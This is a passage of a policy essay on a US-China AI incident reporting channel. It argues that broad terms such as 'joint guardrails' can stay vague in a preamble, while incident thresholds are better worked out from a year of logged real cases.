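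These are strong reasons to begin with vague words, but weaker reasons to keep them. Ambiguity about Taiwan's status helps because both governments have been content to postpone the question, and nobody has to apply the word at short notice. But an officer who has just learned that a chatbot was wrong about a Chinese ship has to decide within hours whether to call Beijing. If the only guidance is the phrase "AI incidents", the easiest decision is to stay silent and explain later that this was not one. Neighbouring states can also measure radioactivity for themselves, which they cannot do with an AI incident. Swedish monitors detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident.

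The two governments could use both methods. "Joint guardrails" and "human control" can stay vague in a preamble, where they state an aim. The incident channel could open without thresholds, and each side could log what it reported and what it wished the other had reported. After a year, their engineers would have real cases to use in writing Annex A. If the channel later became part of a treaty, a consistent record of calls would also help interpret it, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider how the parties apply a treaty. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to map out an action plan for their relationship. A list of five kinds of AI incident would fit easily into such a plan and be much simpler to negotiate than a shared meaning for "safety".
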